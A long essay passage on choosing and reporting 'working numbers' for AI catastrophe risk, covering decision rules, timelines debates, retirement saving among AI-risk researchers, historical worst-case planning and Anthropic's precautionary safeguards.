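Building has its lowest payoff, 60, when the probability of catastrophe is 40%, and delaying has its lowest, 51.2, when it is 3%. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule the government should build, because building has the higher minimum. Yet an official who took "assume the worst" to mean "plan on 40%" would delay, because at 40% delaying is worth 66 and building only 60. The payoffs are invented, and a government with a less hostile rival might well get the opposite answer, but anyone who wants a single figure would still have the problem that the worst probability depends on the option.

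The worst case supplies one number when the same figure is worst for every option. In Bratman's example, high prices hurt the building owner whether he built the house all at once or in two parts, so he could put the top of every price range in his budget.

It also matters whether the planner counts whole outcomes or only the difference she makes. The harder role costs 8 points and cuts the risk of losing 2,000 points by 5%. If she counts whole outcomes, 40% is the worst figure whether or not she volunteers. At 40%, she expects to lose 800 points if she stays at home and 768 if she volunteers, so she should volunteer. If she counts only the difference she makes, the worst figure is 3%, at which volunteering leaves her 5 points worse off, so she should decline.

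Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule concerns whole outcomes, and they distinguish it from a rule for minimising regret. There are good reasons to focus on whole outcomes, as they do. Greaves, Thomas and colleagues (2024) show in *On the desire to make a difference* that people who are cautious about the difference they personally make can choose options that are worse by any reasonable measure of how good the results are likely to be. If everyone in a group is cautious in this way, the group can also end up with a result that all its members consider worse.

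Hill's survey *Decision under Uncertainty* (2018) discusses the complaint that the worst-case rule is too cautious. If a person knows nothing about an urn, the share of black balls might be anything from 0% to 100%. Under the rule, she would then rather bet on black from an urn known to hold 1 black ball and 99 white ones than from this one. She can avoid this by using a narrower set of probabilities, such as 40% to 60%. But then it is unclear whether she narrowed it because she has some opinion about the urn or because she doesn't mind uncertainty much. In the theory, a more cautious person is one with a wider set, so the set reflects both her beliefs and her caution.

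Whether a number has been adjusted for caution matters when one group supplies the facts and another makes the decision. If scientists give a minister a range of 3% to 40%, she needs to know whether they would still have said 40% if they hadn't been trying to be careful.

A milder version of the rule mixes the worst case with the best. An option's value is α times its lowest expected value plus (1 − α) times its highest, where α is a number from 0 to 1 that represents caution. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) adopts this version for a central planner, partly because it requires only the range, not weights within it. This version makes the government's choice less extreme, but it usually still gives two different risk figures, one for each option. With α at 0.75, the government uses a risk of about 31% to judge building and about 12% to judge delaying. The two figures are equal only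 when α is 0.5, where both are 21.5%, the midpoint of the range.

### Weighting scenarios by leverage

Some people plan with a probability different from their credence because they expect their work to matter more in some scenarios than in others. A scenario's leverage is how much difference an action would make if that scenario were real. To weight by leverage, a person multiplies each scenario's probability by its leverage, then divides each result by the total so that the shares add up to 100%.

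A pessimistic safety researcher might be unsure whether making AI safe will turn out to be easy, hard or somewhere in between. If it is easy, other people will probably solve the problem without her, and if it is hard, her work will probably not be enough.

| World | Probability | Risk of catastrophe | Leverage | Probability × leverage | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10% | 5% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 7% |
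| Middling | 20% | 50% | 1 | 0.20 | 69% |
| Hard | 70% | 95% | 0.1 | 0.07 | 24% |

Her credence in catastrophe is 0.1 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% + 0.7 × 95%, or 77%. If she uses the shares in the last column as weights instead, she gets about 58%. She thinks she most likely lives in the hard world, but she should design her research mostly for the middling one.

The 58% is the average risk in the worlds where her work matters, weighted by how much it matters in each. She doesn't think it is the probability of anything. If a friend asks how likely a catastrophe is, her answer is 77%. That figure also applies to choices that don't affect the danger, such as whether to lock her savings away. By Lennertz's standard, it would be irrational to use 58% in her savings calculation, but it is harmless as a summary of where her research could help.

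For choosing between projects, though, the shares are more useful than the summary, and they depend on the project. The leverage column describes her research. A campaign for an international moratorium might achieve nothing in the easy and middling worlds but have a leverage of 0.5 in the hard one. Its expected effect would be 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35, compared with 0.29 for the research. The campaign would be the better choice, even though the hard world's share is only 24% for the research.

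The result is also only as reliable as the guesses about leverage. If her research had a leverage of 0.3 in the hard world instead of 0.1, the weighted figure would rise from 58% to 70%, and the hard world would count slightly more than the middling one. Few people could confidently say whether 0.1 or 0.3 is right.

### Are short timelines higher-leverage?

The best-developed dispute about leverage concerns when powerful AI will arrive. A common argument is that people should act as if it will come soon, even if they think it probably won't. If it does, few people will have had time to work on safety, and the risk will be higher, so each person's work should count for more.

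William MacAskill and Mia Taylor think this leaves too much out. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note they describe as rough, they compare scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. A later date gives people concerned about safety more time to recruit, raise money and understand the problem. They estimate that the effective altruism community has grown by 10% to 25% a year. But governments and other funders will also have had longer to act, leaving less for any one person to add.

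They also argue, more originally, that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. They therefore multiply the reduction in risk by the value of a future without a takeover. To estimate that value, each of them multiplies together the chances of avoiding several other disasters. For 2027, Taylor gives a 76% chance of avoiding an extreme concentration of power and a 97% chance of then avoiding catastrophes such as war or engineered pandemics. She gives a 57% chance that people with good enough values will be in charge, and a 50% chance that they will manage to reflect and bargain well. The product is 0.21. Her figures for 2035 are 80%, 96%, 65% and 55%, which give 0.27.

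On Taylor's numbers, a future without a takeover is worth 1.29 times as much in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027 scenario, and on MacAskill's it is worth 1.54 times as much. Someone who could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore have to cut it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to have more leverage there. MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once may well be able to do this. They doubt that funders can, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a year or two.

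For work on making the future better if there is no takeover, they favour scenarios in which AI arrives more than ten years from now. That work is useful only if humanity avoids a takeover, and they think humanity is more likely to do so if AI arrives later.

MacAskill and Taylor put little weight on the exact ratios. They had expected the future to be most valuable on long timelines, but came to doubt it, largely because China might then lead in AI, which they think would concentrate power more. They say they might have reached a different ranking on another day. The note is therefore better evidence that the usual argument is incomplete than that 2035 is the year to plan for.

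A person's estimate of the risk can also change which AI arrival dates they should focus on. Delaney points out in *What timelines to act on* that if the overall risk is low, much of it probably lies in scenarios where AI arrives unusually soon, so a person who wants to prevent a catastrophe should focus on those. But if the risk is very high, catastrophe may be preventable mostly in scenarios where AI arrives late, and it might be better to work on those. Delaney thinks the reasons for acting on short timelines are slightly stronger and suggests planning around the 30th percentile, meaning the date by which someone thinks there is a 30% chance that powerful AI will have arrived.

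### Borrowing a figure

Many people take their number from a survey or from someone they respect. This can be sensible, because a donor with one free evening is unlikely to improve on the judgement of someone who has studied the question for years. It can also keep people from choosing a figure that suits them, provided they choose the source before they see its number. Published figures vary so widely that anyone who looks at the numbers first can find a respected source to support whatever they already wanted to do.

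Someone who borrows an expert's figure has to convert it to their own event and date. Suppose the planner reads that an expert puts the risk at 10% by 2100, but she needs a figure for the next thirty years. Her figure would be about 4% if the yearly risk is constant, and close to 10% if nearly all the danger comes within those thirty years. The harder role breaks even at 8%, so she can't use the expert's number for that decision until she knows when the expert expects the danger to come.

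Surveys raise a further problem because they usually report medians. If five experts gave the planner's five figures, the reported median would be 10%. But if she trusted all five equally and treated their answers as the possible levels of risk, she should use 15.6% for a choice like volunteering. She would need the individual answers to calculate that figure.

An individual's figure may also be a working number. A campaigner might have chosen it as a warning, or a budget committee might have raised it to be safe. Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20% seems to have served at different times as an estimate and as a warning, so anyone who borrows it should know which they are using. They should also check whether they have already used the source. If the planner set the top of her range at 40% because of a book, and then averages her range with the author's figure, she has counted the author's opinion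 twice.

### Counting the same thing twice

People can count adjustments as well as evidence twice. When someone raises a figure for caution or leverage, the next person to use it may not know about the increase and may add their own.

Say an analyst's average for the risk is 15.6%, and she reports 20% to be cautious. Her manager doubles it to 40% for the same reason. The minister then decides that failing to prevent a catastrophe is four times as bad as economists estimate, and multiplies the expected harm by four. Each of them might defend their own step, but together they have given the danger about ten times the weight it had in the analyst's average. A safety measure with an expected benefit of $1 million now appears to be worth about $10 million.

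The minister's step is the easiest to justify. If the economists have undervalued what a catastrophe would destroy, she is right to correct the value. The other two changed the probability for reasons unrelated to how likely the catastrophe is.

The same mistake with leverage can reverse a decision. The pessimistic researcher's work has an expected effect of 0.29, found by multiplying each world's probability by its leverage. If she forgets that the shares in her table already include leverage and multiplies them by it again, she gets 0.73, two and a half times the correct figure. For the moratorium campaign, the same error gives her 0.12 (the hard world's 24% share times 0.5) instead of 0.35. The research then appears six times as good as the campaign, although the campaign is the better choice.

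A grant-maker can make the same error with Delaney's 30th percentile, which is already earlier than the median date to account for leverage. If they plan around that date and also give quick projects extra credit because short timelines are neglected, they favour those projects twice for the same reason.

A short note beside the number usually prevents this. If the inspection agency writes "20%, raised from an average of 15.6% because shortages cost four times as much", a colleague with a different decision to make can go back to 15.6%.

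## Using a working number in career and life plans

In Bratman's example, a soldier writes a letter in the morning saying he doubts he will live through the day. He then plans his tour of the battlefield, assuming he will be alive to carry it out, since he couldn't plan it otherwise. He can sensibly give his real opinion in the letter and assume survival in the plan, because the letter matters mostly if he dies and the plan matters only if he lives.

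Here too, Paglieri thinks the soldier's beliefs and goals fully explain what he does. The soldier wants to do his duty and thinks despair would stop him. If he had no sense of duty and tended to brood, he might reasonably make no plans and lie low in a trench. This seems to explain why he goes on the tour at all. His premise helps him decide which route to take, but it gives him no reason to set out. Likewise, someone who expects an AI catastrophe can plan her safety research on the assumption that success is possible, but she needs some other reason to choose that career.

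A soldier who plans his afternoon and dies at noon loses only the few minutes he spent planning, but a person who builds a career on a hopeful premise could lose much more.

### Comfortable improbabilities

The pessimistic safety researcher has a credence of 77% in catastrophe but designs her work for the world in which it could help most. Eliezer Yudkowsky warned about a way this can go wrong in an April 2022 post, which announced a strategy of "death with dignity" and was only partly an April Fool's joke. He imagines someone with a clever scheme for saving the world. There are good arguments that the scheme can't work, but the person decides to act as if it will, because otherwise everyone is dead anyway.

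Yudkowsky objects that people rarely stop at one such assumption. Each time they meet another unpleasant fact, they reason that they are doomed if it is true, so they may as well assume it is false. If a person makes five independent assumptions, each with a 40% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 1%. Yudkowsky thinks an expected-value argument could justify at most one such assumption, and that people who reason this way usually don't keep count. He also thinks their schemes tend to do harm and to divert effort from work that might succeed in the world as it is.

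He recommends that people keep working in the world they believe they live in, so they can take advantage of any unexpected good news. To make this bearable when the odds look terrible, he suggests measuring progress by the logarithm of the odds of survival. On that scale, raising humanity's chances from 1% to 2% counts about as much as raising them from 50% to 67%, since both roughly double the odds. The scale may help with morale, but it is a poor way to choose between projects that would help in different scenarios. If the scenarios are equally likely, the improvement from 50% to 67% saves the world about seventeen times as often as the other.

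In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish accepts the strategy but finds the name depressing. He prefers "play to your outs", a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is badly behind will usually lose by playing safe, so she works out which cards could still win her the game (her "outs") and plays as if she will draw one, without fooling herself about how likely that is.

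This sounds like the assumption Yudkowsky warned against, and Ladish admits that people could use the phrase that way. He distinguishes comfortable improbabilities from things that must go right for humanity to avoid extinction. Suppose any successful plan needs a reliable way to test AI systems, companies willing to use it, and governments willing to enforce it, and that each has a 30% chance. The chance of all three is under 3%. A researcher can still reasonably work on the tests and take the other two for granted, because her tests would be useless without them. But if she assumes her favourite testing method will work, she is assuming something that success doesn't require, since a different method might work. She is then likely to miss evidence that she should switch.

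Certainty of doom can be comfortable too. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* predicts catastrophe but doesn't rule out a 3% or 5% chance of escape. Its writer feels drawn to a higher probability of doom because uncertainty is hard to bear and bad news hurts less after giving up hope. A person who raises her working number for that reason will give up on projects that her real opinion would support.

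### Which timelines to plan for

Career advice in 2026 is mostly about when AI will arrive. Delaney, who suggested planning around the 30th percentile, gives reasons to plan for early arrival and reasons to plan for late arrival. If AI arrives soon, it will arrive in a world much like today's, so people can predict more accurately what will help. It is also easier to move from urgent work to slower work than the reverse. But many people in AI safety are junior and will have more influence in ten years, and some work, such as building a movement or negotiating a treaty, has stages that nobody can rush.

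Delaney argues that people with the same credences should specialise differently. Someone with a key job in government or at a leading AI company should concentrate on very short timelines, and a high-school student on longer ones. Suppose both think there is a 30% chance that powerful AI will arrive within four years. The student will still be studying then and can do almost nothing about it, so she can choose her degree on the premise that AI will take longer, without lowering her 30% estimate.

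Toby Ord, a philosopher who wrote a book on existential risk, warns against a bad version of this reasoning in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. In his example, a mayor hears that a volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor carries on as if it won't erupt, because the experts also find that outcome credible. The student and the mayor both plan on the more likely outcome, but the mayor could do a lot to prepare for an eruption, such as planning an evacuation.

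Ord argues that most people should have broad timelines for transformative AI rather than short or long ones. His median date is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to a hundred years away. Even forecasters known for short timelines are less certain than people assume. Ord calculates that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gives a 28% chance of such AI during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after, and 24% later still. Anyone who planned only for the next term because it is the most likely would ignore 65% of the probability.

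Ord applies this to writing a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. He gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving sooner, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. The book is a better choice than a project with immediate effects if it would do more than 1.25 times as much good when it takes effect in time. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have much effect, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI.

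Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with Ord about uncertainty but replied that most people should still focus on short timelines. He gives a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years, and 50% within five. If full automation is the deadline, the book keeps only half its value, so it has to do twice as much good as the quick project to be as good a choice. Greenblatt also thinks that work aimed at early scenarios has more leverage. If this makes the quick project 1.5 times as valuable, the book has to do three times as much good on his figures, and almost 1.9 times as much on Ord's.

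Greenblatt adds that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AI takes longer, while work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AI comes early. That is plausible for technical research but less so for the projects Ord has in mind, which grow slowly for years. In 2009, for example, Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Greenblatt does allow that efforts to improve a future in which humanity survives may have more leverage if timelines are longer, though he isn't convinced.

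Anyone who borrows Greenblatt's 50% should also read his footnote, which says he usually states probabilities close to what he would think without deferring to anyone, so that people don't end up deferring to each other in a circle. His all-things-considered view is a little more spread out, with a later median. He doesn't think the difference matters much, but it could matter to someone for whom writing a book is only barely worthwhile.

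### One income and one set of years

Someone can choose a job because of AI risk and still pay into a pension. One contributor to the forum thread *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you* moved into AI work and now donates only to reducing existential risks, but still saves for retirement, while spending more freely than before. These choices don't require two probabilities. The planner also saves and volunteers, and she used a single figure of 10% to decide what to do with both her bonus and her Saturdays. Someone who uses a high probability for one decision and a low one for the other can end up worse off whatever happens.

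Even when the probabilities agree, plans that are reasonable one at a time may not fit together. An engineer who earns $80,000, lives on $60,000 and saves $15,000 can afford a pay cut of $5,000. If she accepts a safety job at $65,000, she can't keep saving $15,000. She has to compare whole budgets, including one in which she takes the job and saves $5,000.

A researcher who works every evening because AI may arrive in three years can't spend those evenings on a degree that would only be useful in ten. If the short timeline turns out to be wrong, the researcher will have to live through the later years without that degree. Yudkowsky writes that he worked hardest when humanity's chances seemed closer to 50%, and that he used up energy he would need later and partly burned himself out. He doesn't regret it, but he never meant to keep working that way forever.

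The researcher doesn't have to base these plans on premises shared at work, such as the ones Salamon describes. If her team plans its experiments as if AI will arrive in 2029, she can use that date in the laboratory and still rely on her own credences when making decisions about her mortgage.

### Researchers who don't save

In 2025, The Atlantic reported that Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, was not saving for retirement. "I just don't expect the world to be around," he said. Futurism's *AI Death Cult* retold the story and added that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, also expected humanity to be gone by the time he retired. But in The Atlantic's article, Hendrycks expected everything to be "fully automated" by then, "if we're around", so he was treating extinction only as a possibility.

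The same year, Rob Price reported for Business Insider on several people in the AI world who had stopped saving or were running their savings down. Kokotajlo told Price he had less money each year than the year before. Running savings down is riskier than not adding to a pension. By Ord's account, Kokotajlo's own forecast leaves at least a one-in-ten chance that AI won't match top human experts at virtually all mental work until after 2050.

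*Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Soares gave more detail on a podcast in October 2026. He still has the 401(k), an American workplace pension, that he opened at Google, but he hasn't paid into it for ten years. When the host asked whether he saw a greater than 50% chance that humans wouldn't be around in ten years, he replied that it looked to him like "more than 50% that we don't have a decade". He also said he didn't think this was inevitable, and that he does everything he can to stop it.

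A day later, Wilkins (2026) wrote in the headline of *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement* that the reason was "because he's so sure we're all going to die", and mentioned the "certainty" of an AI apocalypse in the summary. Soares does speak with near certainty about the claim in the title of his book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But that claim doesn't cover whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI within ten years, and "more than 50%" leaves open the possibility that no one will.

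His figure appears to be a credence, because it fits how he has used his own money for years and he gave it with a date when asked.

### How much to save

If the engineer puts the chance of a catastrophe before she retires at 25%, and a catastrophe would make her savings worthless, each dollar she saves has about 75% of its usual expected value. That is a reason to save somewhat less, but not to stop saving unless it was barely worthwhile to begin with.

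A simple model shows roughly how much less to save. Suppose an extra dollar is worth half as much to her when she has twice as much to spend, both now and in retirement. Then the best share of her income to save, *s*, makes *s*/(1 − *s*) proportional to *q*, the probability that she will need the money. If she would save 15% when AI posed no danger (*q* = 1), the constant is 0.15/0.85, or about 0.176, so *s*/(1 − *s*) = 0.176 × *q*.

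| Chance that she won't need the money | Share of income to save |
|---|---|
| 0% | 15% |
| 10% | 13.7% |
| 25% | 11.7% |
| 50% | 8.1% |
| 80% | 3.4% |
| 95% | 0.9% |

At a probability of 25%, she cuts her saving by a little over a fifth. A September 2026 Irish Times column, *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030*, asked whether to invest in a pension. If 10% is the total risk, the answer is yes, but at 13.7% of income instead of 15%.

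Under this model, Soares's position is more defensible than one might expect. Suppose he puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 60%. If the danger then ended, someone like the engineer should save 6.6% of her income. If it continued at the same rate for thirty years, the chance of surviving to retirement would be only 6%, and she should save about 1%. Saving nothing is therefore a small mistake at most for someone who believes the 60% figure, but this reasoning doesn't excuse someone who has only accepted it as a working number for choosing research projects.

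Savings could also become unnecessary if AI goes well. According to Briefly's *Trust AI enough to bet your retirement?*, Elon Musk has suggested that saving for retirement will be irrelevant because AI will end the scarcity of money. If the engineer gives that a 15% chance on top of her 25% for catastrophe, *q* falls to 0.6 and her best rate to 9.6%. Kaufman (2024) writes in *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* that he sometimes talks to people who avoid retirement accounts because they expect either catastrophe or abundance. He thinks this is often a mistake, at least in the United States, because the chance that they'll want the money is still large enough to plan for, and there are several ways to withdraw it early.

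Other scenarios favour saving more. If the engineer loses her job to AI at 45 but survives, she will need her savings sooner and more badly than she planned. A reader called Ustice, replying to *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* (Annapurna, 2026), is being more careful with money because strange times may be coming, and notes that someone with an 80% chance of dying within two years still needs a plan for the other 20%, which could last a whole lifetime.

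The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, thinks catastrophe is very likely but still advises people to save most of what they otherwise would. Besides funding retirement, savings let a person take an important but badly paid job at short notice. He advises against large debts other than a mortgage. Someone who borrows money due in 2033, and intends to repay it if the world still exists, has to start preparing now and so gains little from the loan.

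### When to review the number

A working number chosen for one decision can easily outlast it. The planner can limit this by adding three things to her note when she adopts the figure:

- **Date:** "10%, for the volunteering decision, until 1 October."
- **Evidence:** "Reconsider sooner if an AI accident kills a thousand people, if the major powers agree to inspect each other's AI companies, or if the project stops using its volunteers' work."
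- **Exceptions:** "Not for emptying the pension, leaving my profession, or deciding about children. For those, go back to 3% to 40%."

She should choose a date before her next chance to change course. A year suits the volunteering, because she can leave after that. Forecasts in this field also go out of date quickly. Kokotajlo's median has moved from 2027 to 2030 in the past few years.

Naming the evidence in advance helps because almost any week's news about AI can seem important enough to justify a change she already wants to make. The list should include events that would lower the figure as well as events that would raise it. When one happens, she revises her range and then compares it with the break-even probability, which is 8% for the harder role. If an accident moves her range to between 9% and 55%, she should volunteer whichever figure in it is right, so she no longer needs a working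 number for that decision. If a treaty lowers the top of the range to 6%, she should stop volunteering.

She should also list any hopeful premises her plans depend on, give each a rough probability, and multiply the probabilities at every review. Yudkowsky says people fail to keep this count.

The exceptions are choices she couldn't easily undo in October. In 2023, Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* described Joshua Clymer, a student who expected AI to replace most jobs within twenty years and took a gap year from Columbia University. A working number is good enough for a gap year, since a student can usually go back. Giving up on a degree for good or emptying a pension early requires considering the whole range. In the United States, emptying a pension early usually means paying a 10% penalty as well as income tax. Even if the planner puts the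 probability of catastrophe at 40%, she has a 60% chance of reaching retirement and would have to replace the money.

Deciding whether to have children is different again, because waiting too long is as irreversible as going ahead. Mowshowitz advises nearly everyone who wants children to have them, arguing that a life is worth having even if the world ends early. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* describes becoming a parent without knowing whether the child would reach adolescence. Someone who shares Mowshowitz's view would make the same decision whether the probability of catastrophe was 3% or 40%. Anyone who disagrees should at least use the probability they actually believe, rather than a working number they chose for planning their Saturdays.

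If the planner is too busy to do the October review, the 10% lapses. She can finish commitments she has already based on it, but she shouldn't base new ones on it until she has reviewed the range.

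## Using a working number in policy and public statements

If the planner stops using her 10% figure, nobody else has to change anything. But a government that plans on a figure spends other people's money on it, and people who never saw the reasoning will repeat the figure. Governments planned on assumptions they didn't assert long before people discussed p(doom), and some of those assumptions caused trouble.

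### The Stern Review's extinction rate

In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern published a review of the economics of climate change for the British government. He had to decide how much weight to give the welfare of people who will live a century from now. Stern held that a person's welfare matters equally whenever they are born, so the only good reason to discount future people's welfare is that they might never exist. The Stern Review therefore assumed a 0.1% chance each year that humanity would become extinct from any cause, which comes to about 9.5% over a century.

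The Review used 0.1% but did not offer it as its best estimate. It said the figure seemed high, because humanity's long survival would be remarkable if the risk had always been that large. It also argued that the case for a higher rate was weak.

The exact extinction rate hardly mattered. At 0.1% a year, welfare a century from now counts for about 90% as much as welfare today. Halving the rate raises that to 95%, and doubling the rate lowers it to 82%. Stern's refusal to discount welfare for any other reason, such as impatience, mattered much more. William Nordhaus, a leading critic, preferred a rate of 1.5%, which lowers the weight to 22%. The Review's headline results used only Stern's rate. After economists objected, his team published results for higher rates, and at 1.5% the estimated damage from climate change fell by more than half.

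### Britain's worst cases

British emergency planners use a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each major risk. The government's National Risk Register describes this as the worst plausible version of an event, leaving out highly unlikely variations. It is a guide to how much hospitals and councils should prepare for, not a prediction.

In July 2009, during the swine flu pandemic, British officials told the health service to plan for 30% of the population falling ill and up to 0.35% of those people dying. In a country of about 62 million, that meant up to 65,000 deaths, and newspapers put the number in their headlines. Officials cut the worst case to 19,000 in September and to 1,000 in October. The pandemic killed 457 people in Britain.

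The original figure may have been reasonable, because in July nobody knew how deadly the virus was, and a shortage of hospital beds would have been worse than a surplus. But most people heard the figure of 65,000 without a more likely one. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee reviewed the episode in 2011 and urged the government to tell the public about the most probable scenario too.

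A worst case can also describe the wrong threat. The first report of Britain's Covid-19 inquiry, published in 2024, found that the country had prepared mainly for a flu pandemic. It recommended planning for a wider range of scenarios instead of relying on a single worst case.

### The one percent doctrine

In November 2001, American intelligence officers briefed Vice President Dick Cheney on Pakistani scientists who had met Osama bin Laden. According to Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Cheney replied that if there was a 1% chance the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response". He added that this was not about "our analysis".

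Cheney was distinguishing belief from acceptance. He left the analysts' estimate at 1%, but the premise he proposed for deciding what to do was an outcome rather than a probability. It treated the threat as certain, which made it a hundred times more likely than the evidence supported. Suppose an attack would mean a loss of 1,000 points, and a response that would certainly prevent it would mean a loss of 50. At 1%, the response prevents an expected loss of only 10, so it isn't worth taking. If the attack is treated as certain, the response seems to prevent a loss of 1,000.

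The legal scholar Cass Sunstein discusses the doctrine in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007) and objects that drastic precautions carry their own risks. If an invasion has a 1% chance of starting a far worse war, the doctrine would seem to require treating that war as certain too, and so would forbid both invading and not invading.

Suskind complains that the doctrine made suspicion a sufficient reason for action, so evidence mattered less and less. Cheney also failed to keep analysis and response apart in public. In August 2002 he told an audience of veterans that there was "no doubt" that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. This was a false claim about the evidence. He may have believed it, but listeners could not tell whether "no doubt" described the intelligence or the policy.

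### Economic models with an assumed risk

Economists who study advanced AI need some probability of catastrophe for their models. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (first circulated in 2025, revised April 2026), Growiec and Prettner ask how much extinction risk an ideal government, acting for all of humanity, would accept in exchange for much faster economic growth. They decline to predict the probability of catastrophe itself.

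They split the risk into four probabilities. The first, *p*₁, is the chance that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives within some period. If it does, *p*₂ is the chance that it takes over the most important decisions. If it takes over, *p*₃ is the chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start. If they don't, *p*₄ is the chance that the AI can't correct its goals when they later turn out to be wrong. Then

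p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

If all four are 50%, the first term is 12.5% and the second is 6.25%, for a total of about 19%. Growiec and Prettner work out similar sets of values to match the p(doom) of well-known people, but warn readers not to attribute the values to those people.

In the main example, AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, and the government discounts the future at 3% a year. The highest extinction risk the government should accept depends on θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

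| θ | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

When θ is above 1, welfare has a ceiling that no amount of wealth can exceed, so even explosive growth can't make up for much risk of extinction. Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5 because most studies of people's actual choices put θ above 1. They are right to print the whole table, since a reader who saw only the 0.28% would never guess how much it depends on θ. (One sentence in the paper gives it as 0.0028%, but the paper's own table and discussion show that this is a slip.)

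The 0.28% also depends on people's current consumption, which the tables don't vary. The model measures consumption in multiples of the minimum needed to survive, and its results can be reproduced by assuming a current multiple of about 47,000. That looks like a yearly sum in dollars, which would mean survival costs one dollar a year. If people consume 100 times the minimum instead, the same formula gives an acceptable risk of about 6%, more than twenty times as high.

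Growiec and Prettner conclude that even at the very low p(doom) of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, the government should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to remove the risk. But their calculation uses a risk about 200 times larger than his. It sets *p*₃ and *p*₄ at 1% each, for a risk of about 2%, which is the risk after an AI takeover. Their own illustration of LeCun's view gives a takeover only a 0.5% chance, which makes his p(doom) about 0.01%.

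Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, had modelled the same trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In one example, AI raises growth to 10% a year and adds a 1% chance of extinction for every year that people use it. With θ at 1, it is best to use AI for about forty years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a higher θ, much less risk is acceptable.

In a 2025 paper on how much to spend on reducing the risk, Jones notes that US agencies value preventing one death at around $10 million. Removing a 1% risk of death would then be worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. Jones uses the 1% to illustrate the calculation, so it would be a misreading to cite him as believing that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone.

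### Anthropic's precautionary safeguards

A company can also act on an assumption that involves no probability. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stricter set of safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). They include filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and extra security against theft of the model. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, Anthropic had to apply these safeguards once a model reached a certain level of ability, or once the company could no longer show that the model was well below that level.

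Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed the safeguards. It said it was using them anyway because its policy allowed it to err on the side of caution and because it wanted to test and improve them before they became necessary. It added that it might remove them if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold.

This was a clear public statement of an accepted premise, but it still confused at least one reader. A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quoted the company's description of its decision as "precautionary and provisional" and was unsure how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic was treating as if it had.

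The company has since found that this kind of caution is hard to advocate to others. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a rewritten policy and explained that its thresholds had been much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't make a strong argument that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. It had applied safeguards in such cases, but it had only a weak case for asking governments and other companies to do the same, because it could honestly say only that it was treating the models as dangerous, not that they were.

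The safeguards are no longer provisional. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, commits the company to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons. The company has also become more definite about some newer models. gentic.news reports that it judged Claude Mythos 5 to have reached this threshold but not a higher one for new types of weapons. It applied the protections for both, so it is still acting as if the model had reached the higher threshold.

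Accepting a premise also means acting on it, and Anthropic did so less thoroughly than its announcement suggested. In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that the filters had not run on its contractors' conversations with the models between May 2025 and April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* considers this the most serious item in the report. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research group GovAI, welcomes the new risk reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

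### What a public body owes

The planner can keep her reasons in a notebook because she bears most of the consequences of her choice. People who live under a public decision can't opt out of it or object to an assumption they don't know about. A public body therefore has to tell them four things.

An organization that uses a working number in public should say that the figure is an assumption and give its actual estimate or range alongside it. The Stern Review did part of this when it said that its own extinction rate seemed high. The swine flu planners needed to publish a most likely number of deaths as prominently as the worst case.

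A policy or public statement that uses a working number should give the reason for choosing it, because the relevant objections depend on that reason. If an agency plans on 10% because its departments need a common figure, a critic can suggest another figure they could all use. If it chose 10% because preparing too little would be worse than preparing too much, a critic can dispute how bad each mistake would be. The reason should also still justify using the figure once it is made public, as Salamon's test for deception requires.

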